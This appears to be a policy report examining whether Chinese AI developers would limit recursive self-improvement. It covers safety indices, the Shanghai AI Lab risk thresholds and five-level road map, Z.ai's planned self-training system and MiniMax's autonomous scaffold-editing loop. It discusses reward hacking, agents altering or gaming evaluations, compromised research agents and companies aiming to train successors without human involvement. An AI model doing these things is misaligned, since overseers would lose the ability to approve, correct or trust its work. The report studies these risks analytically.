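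These scores may not be good evidence of how companies would handle self-improvement, since no indicator measures whether a person approves the decisive steps of a training run. The closest area is "existential safety", which includes how companies monitor and control models that they use internally. The Chinese companies all failed in this area, along with Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI did best in it, but several experts described them as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", so a company can get a high score while doing what limits on automated research are meant to prevent.

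The Index also mostly measures what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and cannot verify what companies claim. Chinese companies publish much less, so their real practices may be better than their grades, though they may also be worse. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns against superintelligence and counts a signature on its own statement in a company's favour.

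According to the Index, the "Peng Zhang" who signed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence is Z.ai's chief executive, and he is the only head of any of the nine companies to have signed. Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, none of them from the leadership. Z.ai still got an F for existential safety, which is a reason not to read too much into an executive's signature.

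Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor measures the models themselves, giving each a risk index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In an early edition, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose over one year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. The risk indices of the DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen (Alibaba) families rose sharply early on and then fell, at least for cyberattacks. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, so it is hard to accuse it of favouring American companies.

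The 2026 editions are less comforting. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in its headline on the first-quarter results that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase could come from a change of method.

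Companies may do more about misuse than about loss of control because they fix what others complain about. Users and regulators quickly notice when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, but they can't tell when a model has become harder to supervise inside the company that trained it. If this explanation is right, outside pressure alone will do little to make a company careful about successor training.

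ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT also tests models. In July 2025 it rated 15 from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, placing one in its safest category, three at low risk, nine at medium and two at high. A body attached to a ministry was therefore willing to rate models from the country's best-known developers as risky. Officials could eventually use its newer tests for deception and loss of control to identify models that are unfit to run experiments unsupervised, but testing a finished model cannot show how much of its training people approved.

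### What companies did in 2026

The best-known case of a Chinese company holding back is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay publishing the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run or modify it, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners, and contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of such attacks for as long as those models are offered.

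A two-week delay is short, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Still, the delay was a real sacrifice for Z.ai, which competes partly by publishing good models quickly, and the company announced a danger in its own product that it could have kept quiet about. Both are decent evidence of unilateral restraint on release. But Z.ai could still use GLM-5.3 for its own research during the delay, and there is no sign that it paused any training. By contrast, OpenAI's two-week pause over the summer stopped some training.

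Concordia AI reports that Moonshot has limited offensive cyber use of Kimi. As with GLM-5.3, the limit applies to what outsiders can do with the model. Moonshot did this even though it was not among the 17 companies that signed in 2024, which suggests that the commitments are not the main reason Chinese companies add safeguards. Worry about hacking, or about how officials would react to it, seems a more likely reason.

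According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Seed, its model-building arm, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, leads it. This looks like the specialised team with a named leader that Commitment I calls for.

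However, the department's reported work is nearly all about data. It grew out of a data team from 2023, and it finds, cleans and checks training data and generates synthetic data, which is text and other material that AI systems produce for training. Its influence over the data could put it in a good position to supervise training, but the department could just as easily speed training up. Generating synthetic data is also one of the steps that developers are automating.

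Concordia AI lists training-related work by DeepSeek on reducing reward hacking in agents, where a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. In self-improvement, an agent that cheats on its own experiments would choose bad successors. Solving this problem would also remove one of the practical reasons for keeping a person involved, so the work is hard to count as restraint.

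A company could adopt all of these measures and still intend to let its models train their successors. Limits on release and misuse protect the public from people who have the model. A limit on successor training would slow the company down, and no Chinese company has publicly accepted such a slowdown.

### Converged, or too general to test

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, made the best case for convergence between the Seoul and Chinese commitments in January 2025. Under both, companies agree to attack their own models to find severe dangers, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up teams responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and he thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. He also sees a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining the international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance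 Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

He therefore hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments. Only two more had done so by the spring of 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba still had not signed in June 2026. The main difference between the texts, as Singer noted, is that the Seoul commitments are built around red lines and the Chinese ones are not. He thinks this is because Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have seemed too restrictive. If he is right, a limit on automated research would meet the same objection, probably a stronger one, because it would slow down the companies that the government most wants to succeed.

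The opposite view is that the promises are too vague to mean anything. One of the Index's experts dismissed the commitments signed by companies without a framework of their own as "generic and used only as a reference". This is mostly right about the Chinese text. An outsider can check whether a company has a safety team, but would struggle to show that its baselines were not "realistic" or that its research on agents was not vigorous. A breach of the Seoul commitments is easier to show because they require companies to publish a safety framework, which Z.ai has not done. So Chinese and Western companies have converged on the same procedures, but the Chinese ones have mostly avoided commitments that outsiders could show they had broken.

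Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute finds that the American companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have replaced it. In a close race, a company that promised to pause only if its rivals did would probably behave like one that never promised to pause. The remaining American advantage is that the leading companies publish thresholds for automated research and some test results, which gives outsiders a chance to notice the danger early.

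The Chinese commitments also contain no offer to stop if others stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they support having the option of a slowdown if leading companies in several countries, including China, stop together on verifiable terms. The 17 Chinese signatories signed without conditions and had little need for any, because DeepSeek can run a safety team and test its models regardless of what OpenAI does. Their signatures are therefore almost no evidence about whether they would accept a joint limit on successor training.

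The Index criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity". This is a poor safety strategy because it fails whenever officials are slow or badly informed. But it implies that these companies would expect the state to set any limit on AI self-improvement, and that they would have little ground for refusing if it did.

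## Shanghai AI Laboratory: a risk framework and a road map to self-improving AI

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published both a limit on self-improving AI and what looks like a plan for it. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI and released in July 2025, sets thresholds at which a developer should add safeguards or stop, and treats uncontrolled AI research as one of the dangers. *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by 35 researchers from the laboratory, ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, describes five levels by which AI systems could take over their own improvement.

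People can quote the framework to argue that China would hold back and the road map to argue that it would not, so it matters whether the two documents contradict each other.

### How the thresholds work

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes two lines for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable risk. If a model is below the yellow line, its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If the model is between the two lines, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control how it deploys the model. If the model crosses the red line, the developer has to suspend "development and/or deployment".

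The laboratory identifies dangers by considering the environment a model works in, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For the engineer whose AI agents run 500 training experiments, the capability is the agents' skill at designing a successor. The environment is the company's computers, and the danger depends greatly on whether the agents can start a full-sized training run on them without a person unlocking anything. The threat could come from the agents, if they have picked up goals of their own, or from an outsider who has tampered with them. The same model could therefore be fairly safe in one company and dangerous in another, and a threshold based only on test scores would not reflect that difference.

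Because the rule says "and/or", a developer whose model was past the red line for AI research could withhold it from customers, keep using it in-house to train a successor, and claim to have followed the rule. That loophole closes if "deployment" includes internal use, which Google DeepMind's framework does consider. Otherwise, only suspending development would stop successor training.

The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) compares the fairly concrete thresholds that American companies have published for the same danger. OpenAI's "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. At that level, the company would have to halt development until it had defined suitable safeguards, and withholding the model would not be enough. One sign of reaching it is that generations of models keep improving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took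 in 2024, or about ten weeks if a generation took a year then. Google DeepMind's threshold is an AI system that could replace a whole team working on AI capabilities at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic's is a system that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that sharply sped up development. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to apply.

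The Shanghai rule is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. As the laboratory describes it, whether a developer must stop depends on which zone its model is in, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Taken at face value, the laboratory is asking for unilateral restraint, though mostly from other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their frameworks for their own models. The laboratory can decide what to do with the models it trains, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have made no promise to follow its framework.

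In November 2026 Concordia AI published a second framework, for open-weight models, jointly with Z.ai, one of the leading developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. Z.ai had no published framework in June, so this is progress, although lending staff to a joint document is a smaller step than adopting it as company policy. Open weights make any stop rule harder to apply. Once a company has published a model, anyone with enough computers can use it to train a successor, and the company can no longer prevent this by suspending its own development, so it would have to test for the danger before release.

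### What the laboratory found when it tested models

In July 2025 the laboratory tested the latest models in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed even the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. Most models were also in the green zone for self-replication, where a model makes working copies of itself, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone.

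This difference is not surprising, because copying takes less skill. A model that copies itself has to find its own files and a machine with enough room, then start the program, which mainly requires the skills of a system administrator. Training a better model requires research, which was much harder for the models of mid-2025. The scientists' red line covers copying and improvement in the same clause, but the two call for different precautions. Good computer security can stop a model from copying itself to an outside machine, but it does much less to control research agents that the company has deliberately let into its training systems.

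Under the framework, the developers of the yellow-zone models should have strengthened their safeguards and controlled deployment. The laboratory could publish the finding but had no power to make another organisation act on it.

The newest edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5, came out in February 2026 and covers five areas. It no longer includes biological and chemical risks or collusion between AI systems, but it keeps uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. For AI research, the laboratory now concentrates on "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. For instance, an agent that handles customer complaints might record that refunds earn good ratings and start giving them to people who never asked, even though nobody has retrained the underlying model.

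Mis-evolution is a realistic worry, because agents that keep notes and write small programs for later use are already common. But it is a different problem from a model that can run a full training project. An agent could pass every test of how it manages its memory and still be good enough at research to design its successor. The reassuring July 2025 result on AI research covers models now more than a year old, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence about the models of late 2026.

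The February edition also contains safeguards that the laboratory proposed and tested, which it presents as a preliminary path to deploying frontier AI securely. The safeguards fit the "AI-45° Law" that the laboratory follows, which holds that safety should improve in step with capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. On this view, self-improving AI is acceptable as long as safety keeps up, which makes it less surprising that the laboratory's researchers also worked on a road map towards it.

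### The five levels

The road map counts an improvement as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a report first published by the South China Morning Post. A chatbot that corrects one of its answers therefore does not qualify.

The levels differ in how many of the decisions the AI system makes. The examples here involve a hypothetical company that wants to improve its programming model.

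| Level | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Engineers write the training recipe and the model runs it overnight |
| 2 | Diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | The model finds that it fails on database code and picks a training method to correct this |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next | The model chooses to learn a new programming language and writes its own exercises |
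| 4 | Decides how to adapt after deployment | The model keeps learning from its users' projects |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | The model replaces its training method with a better one, which its successor inherits |

A-Evolve-Training, a system from earlier in 2026, tried different approaches to training a language model with 30 billion parameters and used earlier results to change later experiments, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. The model's benchmark results improved slightly over four cycles. This looks most like Level 2, since the system was choosing fixes for a model within a process that people had set up.

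The researchers also placed 491 existing papers on their ladder. They put 75.4% (about 370 papers) at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% (about 29) at Level 5, the highest. The levels are based on who makes the decisions and are a poor guide to how good the results are. A small program that rewrites its own training rule could count as Level 5 even if it gains almost nothing by doing so. Nobody has yet shown sustained gains across successive generations of models. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly finds that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

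Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments like A-Evolve-Training offer a convincing path to full RSI. He points out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades. It is far harder, he says, to build an AI system that does research on its own, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world. He is right that four cycles of small gains prove very little. But an AI system does not need to design hardware to train its successor, because it could use the computers its developer already owns.

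The researchers expect progress to be uneven. They think programming offers the clearest route because tests show at once whether a change to the software works, while robotics, science and medicine provide slower and more expensive feedback. AI research is largely programming too. It is slower than ordinary programming when testing an idea requires training a full-sized model, but small experiments are quick and agents can run a great many of them.

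### Why the researchers expect an advantage

According to CNA, the researchers expect that automating AI research could give a developer a competitive advantage and shorten development cycles while cutting the labour and computing needed to build a model. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* also presents rising costs as the problem RSI might help solve.

A company that wanted RSI for a competitive advantage would lose little by giving it up if its rivals verifiably did the same. But the lower costs from RSI are useful with or without rivals, particularly to Chinese developers, who have less computing power than American ones. A Chinese company that accepted a joint limit would therefore lose something even if everyone else kept to it, and Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for something in return.

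The savings are not certain, though, because RSI itself needs a lot of computing power, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a full training run costs $100 million and 500 automated experiments find a way to make it 20% cheaper. The company saves $20 million on the run, so it comes out ahead on that run only if the experiments cost less than $40,000 each on average. The savings grow if later models can use the same method, which gives companies a reason to continue the process once they have started.

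### Which safeguards and human roles remain at the top

The researchers say that genuine RSI requires strict safeguards. CNA describes one of these, a verified testing environment where an update must prove safe and beneficial before deployment. The researchers are right to be concerned about the tests, because an AI system could raise its scores by exploiting flaws in a test or by selecting favorable results.

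Picking the highest scorer can mislead even an honest system. Suppose it trains 20 candidates that are all equally good, and luck typically moves each score up or down by two points. The highest scorer will then score nearly four points above its real ability, purely because it was the luckiest. If the system treats that as progress and builds on it, it may spend many cycles without improving. So developers have a commercial reason to want reliable tests, as well as a safety reason.

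According to The Rundown AI, the road map allows people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases even at Level 5. Allowing these roles is weaker than requiring them, although the researchers accept that RSI needs human oversight. Their guidance would have been much clearer if they had said that a system with nobody in these roles should not run.

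If people filled all four roles, even a Level 5 system might fall short of autonomous successor training. OpenAI's list of decisions reserved for its staff is a useful comparison. People would still choose the priorities, control whether the system could scale up, and decide on release. But they would no longer judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is a large part of researchers' daily work.

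Protecting the evaluations is probably the most important of the four. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents inside a laboratory have insider access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and that a compromised agent could subtly influence the development of future systems. A person who relies on test results to veto unsafe releases cannot do so reliably if the agent can alter the tests.

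### Whether the two documents conflict

Reaching a given level on the ladder does not in itself breach the framework's thresholds. A Level 5 system that produces tiny gains on a small model could be in the green zone, while a Level 2 system might be past the yellow line if it fixed its own weaknesses faster than anyone could review the fixes. The framework also covers *uncontrolled* AI research, and a system is still under control, at least on paper, if people control its resources, tests and releases. The two documents would conflict in practice if a developer climbed the ladder, found that its model was past the red line, and carried on.

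The scientists' rule that no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance is harder to reconcile with the top of the ladder, where people have only a veto. A system that needs approval waits until somebody gives it, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead unless somebody objects. Agents that work day and night will make many decisions when nobody is watching.

The veto also covers releases, by which time the successor already exists. To satisfy the red line, a person would have to decide before the system started training a full-sized model. People could do this through their power to grant resources, if they used it for each large training run. If they granted a year's computing power in January, they would be in the same position as the engineer who approved a budget and saw only the finished model.

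Level 4 may make the red line harder to apply than Level 5 would. A model that keeps learning from its users could improve itself thousands of times between human decisions, so nobody could approve each change. The developer would have to approve the whole process and limit how far the model could drift before a person examined it again. At the first three levels, a person can easily approve each full training run, even if the AI system did most of the preparation. The laboratory's February work on mis-evolution deals with a mild version of the Level 4 problem, so its safety researchers are at least testing for the right kind of failure.

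The risk framework and the road map are compatible if developers treat human control as compulsory, but the road map does not require them to. Much the same is true of OpenAI's safety framework and its plan for an automated AI researcher.

### A way of sorting research, or a statement of intent

Kayla Blomquist, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks the paper does not offer a practical road map but could help people assess the technical difficulties and safety risks of more autonomous systems. Her view is well supported because the researchers gave no timetable, their preprint had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in October, and much of it sorts other people's papers into categories.

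Many other researchers were publishing similar work at the time. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites the road map, two surveys of AI systems that improve AI and a formal framework for RSI, all from August and September. Sarma and colleagues produced their own taxonomy in October, which does not suggest that RAND intends to build self-improving AI.

CNA describes the same paper as a sign that Chinese researchers are "setting their sights on a crucial new front" in the race with the United States. This reading also has some support, because the title presents the last human-built AI as a goal. The Rundown AI also notes that the researchers present RSI as a milestone, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treat heavy automation of AI research as an area of risk. That contrast is a little unfair, because it compares a research paper with the companies' safety policies, and OpenAI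 is pursuing RSI too.

ByteDance's involvement is better evidence of intent than the title. A university group can describe Level 5 but do little to build it, whereas ByteDance trains large models and has the computers to try. Still, letting its staff work on the road map does not commit the company to following it, just as Li Hang's signature did not commit the company to the scientists' red line.

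The laboratory appears in both documents, but different people may have written them. Xia Hu, a corresponding author of the February risk report, appears to be the Xia Hu of the same laboratory who worked on Zhou, Yang and colleagues' *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a separate paper on how RSI might extend to physical machines. If so, at least one senior person there sees no contradiction between measuring the dangers of self-improvement and helping to bring it about.

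Research on self-improving AI is also hard to treat as distinctively Chinese, since American and Chinese researchers publish on it together. That paper's 30 authors include three from Shanghai AI Laboratory and others from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Blomquist's reading therefore seems closer to the truth, although the road map still counts against the idea that Chinese researchers regard successor training as off limits. At least 35 of them, some at a state-backed laboratory, publicly described it as a goal, and they would probably have been more careful if they had expected the authorities to disapprove. But a real programme would also need a budget, a supply of computers and a rough date, and for evidence of those one has to look at the companies.

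## Z.ai and MiniMax: plans for models that train themselves

Z.ai has a budget, a supply of computers and a rough date for building a model that trains itself. In September 2026 it raised $5 billion and announced that about 60% of the net proceeds would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026). In March, MiniMax, another listed Chinese developer, had published an account of how one of its models helped to develop itself. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments, and Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the scientists' red line. If any Chinese developers planned to keep a person in charge of every training run, these two would probably say so.

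### What Z.ai told its investors

The 60% comes to about $3 billion, but only some of it will pay for self-training. *智譜配股兼發可換股債 共籌約393億元* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, groups the self-training system with large-scale training, running models for customers, and buying and upgrading computers. It gives no separate figure for the system, so its share could be most of the money or very little.

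The total is still about nine times what Z.ai spent on research and development in the first half of the year, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai expects to have spent everything it raised by the end of June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. It sold the new shares for HK$714 each, less than half the HK$1,588 it got in July, so it evidently wanted the money soon.

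Neither Reuters nor am730 explains what "fully self-training" means or mentions a person approving the results. The closest thing to a definition is in the July filing, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), which Z.ai issued under its previous English name. Under the heading "Self-Evolving", the company says it "aims to enable AI to train AI". Its models would write their own code, clean and generate data, and train other models. They would also create new knowledge by competing against each other, and rewrite their own code inside "secure sandboxes", computing environments cut off from other systems.

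A company could do all of this and still have a person approve each full-sized training run, but the filing does not require that. A sandbox limits where a model can rewrite its code, but a person or a program must then decide whether the new code is good enough to move to the computers where Z.ai trains its real models. If an engineer makes that decision, Z.ai would be roughly where OpenAI says it is now, whereas leaving it to another model would automate one of the decisive steps.

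Other parts of the filing suggest that Z.ai wants to automate that decision too. The company wants agents that can judge their own work, and a "society" of thousands of agents that review code and allocate resources among themselves. In the Shanghai road map, granting resources and protecting the tests were among the few jobs that people could keep at the highest level of self-improvement. Z.ai does not say that these agents would be in charge of training, and allocating resources might only mean dividing a budget that a person has set. But an investor reading the filing would expect people to make fewer decisions over time.

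Z.ai also promises "rigorous safety governance" in the filing. It plans research on ways to constrain models and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and it wants to hire more safety specialists. This work is sensible and would make human approval more meaningful if Z.ai required it. But the only formal obligation in the filing is to account to investors for how the company spends the money, which pushes Z.ai towards building the system.

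### What Z.ai's models do today

Z.ai's current practice is much more modest. In its interim results, the company describes abilities progressing from chat through coding, agents and "co-work" to "Autonomous AI", in which a model pursues long-term objectives "without human supervision". It says its work in the first half of 2026 lay between coding and co-work, in which a professional reviews what the model has done.

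Z.ai's best example of a model improving the system it runs on is an agent powered by GLM-5.3. The agent helped engineers find what was slowing the system down, and write and tune operators, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. This halved the time needed to develop an operator. Z.ai says this was the first time such a feedback loop had worked inside the company. But the engineers were in charge, and the agent was making a finished model cheaper to run, which is very different from designing the next one.

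Z.ai comes closer to self-training, because some of its training data comes from models working with or against each other on long tasks. Z.ai filters and checks the records of this work and uses them for further training. The model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) also reports results on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can improve another model by training it further.

GLM-5.3 shows how little training a more capable successor may need. It has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says the only difference is one month of extra training on long tasks. In the company's own coding tests, the share of tasks completed from start to finish rose by more than 50%. People ran this training, but an automated system could probably take over this kind of work before other kinds. A regulator who looked only for very large training runs from scratch would miss this kind of extra training.

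### Tang Jie's case for self-training

Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, set out the thinking behind these plans in a letter on 11 July. *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, an account of the letter on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that Tang thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about two years away. Under his unusually demanding definition, AGI would match the combined intelligence of all humanity and could produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

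Tang gives two reasons for letting models train themselves. First, good text written by people is running out, so developers must use computing power to generate new data if they want better models. Second, he suspects that leading American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips so that their models can train themselves.

If Z.ai is mainly worried about American self-training, a verified American halt would remove much of its motive to do the same, but it would not relieve a shortage of data. A joint limit that let models generate data but required a person to approve each full training run would address both concerns. Z.ai would lose some speed but keep its source of data.

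Tang's approach to safety could make human approval seem less necessary. He wants to replace safety features added from outside with ethics, social norms and national law built into the values the model acts on. He argues that users can remove an added filter by retraining the model, but that deeper values would survive. Human approval is also an outside check, so if Z.ai trusted its models' values enough, it might see little reason to have an engineer review each successor. A small error in those values could then pass from one generation to the next unnoticed.

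He proposes to address this danger through interpretability, which would let researchers check whether the model had adopted the values. The letter announces spending on the scale of 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), nearly five times the company's entire research and development budget for the first half of 2026. The July filing mentions interpretability but allocates no money to it. Built-in obedience to national law could also favour restraint, because a model made this way ought to refuse to train a successor without any approval that Chinese law required.

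By November Tang was using the standard term, RSI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he called it a critical pathway to AGI that could transform research while creating new risks for human oversight. This is a welcome admission from somebody building the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar admissions, and Z.ai, like them, is still developing it.

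The most important technical limit in Z.ai's plans is whether a model can tell when it is wrong. In its interim results, Z.ai treats this ability as the threshold between co-work and Autonomous AI, and says that a business cannot work at a level the model has not reached. Z.ai therefore has a commercial reason to keep people involved until models can recognize their own errors. That reason may not last long, since Tang wrote in July that the most advanced models had already begun to evaluate themselves.

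### MiniMax's loop, step by step

MiniMax's post "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution" gives much more detail about what the company's model did. MiniMax had an early version of M2.7 build a research scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, instructions and a memory. The company's reinforcement learning team then used this scaffold in its daily work.

A researcher first discusses an experiment idea with the agent. The agent reviews earlier research, prepares the data and launches the experiment, following a preset specification. While the experiment runs, the agent reads the logs, fixes faulty code and analyses the results. Researchers step in for "critical decisions and discussions". MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30–50% of this workflow.

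If that range refers to working time, and the model did its share instantly, the team would work 1.4 to 2 times as fast, because the rest would still take people as long as before. That is a large gain for a company, but it wouldn't produce runaway progress. MiniMax's range is also hard to compare with Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its research, since a model can handle half the steps of a project without leading any of it.

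In a separate experiment M2.7 worked alone. The task was to make a model better at programming by changing the scaffold around it. M2.7 went through more than 100 rounds of the same cycle:

1. Study the attempts that failed.
2. Plan a change.
3. Edit the scaffold's code.
4. Run the tests again.
5. Compare the results with the earlier ones.
6. Keep the change or undo it.

One change M2.7 kept was a check for loops. An agent can get stuck repeating a command that doesn't work, and a few lines of code can detect this and make it try something else. M2.7 also wrote more specific working instructions and searched for the best settings for how randomly the model picks words and how strongly it avoids repetition. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%.

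No person intervened during the 100 rounds, but M2.7 did not train a successor. Its parameters stayed the same, and the improvement came from better software and settings. People had also chosen the task. The 30% gain is probably somewhat too high, since some of the changes M2.7 kept will have scored well only by luck. MiniMax does not report testing the changes on new problems, which would show how much of the gain was real.

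M2.7 did train small models in another test. MiniMax entered it in 22 machine-learning competitions that can each run on a single graphics chip, and gave it 24 hours in each of three trials. In the best trial it won 15 medals, nine of them gold. Its average medal rate was 66.6%, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 and behind GPT-5.4 (71.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (75.7%). So M2.7 was close to the best American models of the time at small-scale training. But each competition comes with a clear question and a scoring rule, which a company designing its next large model has to work out for itself.

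MiniMax says it ran these competitions as a step towards "full autonomy" in self-evolution. It expects a gradual transition to AI systems coordinating data, training and evaluation "without human involvement". This is the plainest endorsement of autonomous successor training by any of the Chinese companies. It is a prediction with no date, but MiniMax is running experiments towards that outcome and does not say that anyone should approve it.

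MiniMax had said a month earlier, in February, that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code (code that its programmers had accepted into its projects), according to *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026). Anthropic gave the same figure for itself in June. The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. An engineer can decide to try a new training method, ask for it in one sentence and receive 2,000 lines of code. By that measure, AI did nearly all the work, even though the engineer made the important decision.

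Both companies had good reason to exaggerate, because they need investors and "self-evolution" is likely to appeal to them more than "better debugging". But the details in MiniMax's post are mostly mundane, which makes them easier to believe. Even if the companies did exaggerate how close they are to models that train themselves, that would not suggest they want to avoid building them.

### Other Chinese projects

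The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, was working on a similar loop in September 2025. According to Qian, its software records how agents use tools on real tasks and feeds the records directly into model training, which the institute calls a "self-evolving closed loop". Its system also discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days, or about one every half hour. A person could not study each design properly at that rate, but could still choose which to train at full size.

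DeepSeek developed its own scaffold in August 2026. CNA reports that it gives models more freedom to work through long tasks, run code and use other software. Coding agents generally need these abilities, so the scaffold is only weak evidence that DeepSeek plans to have its models improve themselves, though its researchers could use it for that.

Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, was more direct at a state-backed technology forum in March. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she named "self-evolution" as the coming year's main trend in AI and said her team could already see a practical path to it. Major policymakers were in the audience, and she presumably did not expect them to object.

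Yao Shunyu, a leading AI researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, gives a different reason why Chinese companies might move slowly. At a Beijing summit in January, he argued that China has plenty of talent but too few people willing to make very risky bets (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). In his view, researchers prefer problems that somebody has already shown to be solvable and hesitate over those like continual learning, where nobody knows whether the idea will work.

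If Yao is right, Chinese companies may leave the riskiest parts of self-improvement to the Americans and then follow quickly. He said that once others had proved pretraining possible, Chinese teams were confident they could work it out within months. Their caution comes from a fear of wasting money and careers, so an American success would remove it.

### How much each system does alone

The systems fall into three broad groups. In assisted work, people direct the AI system throughout. In delegated work, the system runs a whole cycle of improvement within a task people have set. In autonomous work, it would also take the decisive steps in training a successor.

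| System | What the AI system does | What people still do | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scaffold | Works through long tasks and runs code | Set the task | Assisted or delegated, depending on the user |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 agent | Helps to write and tune low-level code | Lead the engineering | Assisted |
| MiniMax's research workflow | Runs and repairs experiments | Choose ideas and make critical decisions | Assisted, with some delegation |
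| MiniMax's 100-round loop | Edits its scaffold, then keeps or undoes each change | Set the goal | Delegated |
| Shanghai Innovation Institute's system | Finds new network designs and collects training data | Set up the search | Delegated |
| A-Evolve-Training | Tries training methods on a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds | Set the task | Delegated |
| Z.ai's "fully self-training system" (planned) | Writes code, makes data and trains other models | Unspecified | Delegated or autonomous |
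| MiniMax's long-term aim | Coordinates data, training and evaluation | Nothing at these stages | Autonomous |

A-Evolve-Training is the existing system closest to successor training because it changed how a fairly large model learned. Live Science reports that it was a research experiment with modest gains, so it is better evidence of what is technically possible than of what any Chinese company intends.

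None of the existing systems, Chinese or American, is in the autonomous group. Z.ai's plan could belong in either of the last two groups, because the filing doesn't say who approves a successor.

### Building the parts without the name

Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Chinese companies build the parts of recursive self-improvement (RSI) without calling it that. Automating coding and experiments is useful to any software company, whatever its views on AGI. Qian points out that neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai Innovation Institute used the term RSI or its Chinese equivalent when describing their work, and that the institute presented its loop as part of the government's drive to spread AI through the economy. Western analysts who search Chinese documents for the term could therefore miss this kind of work.

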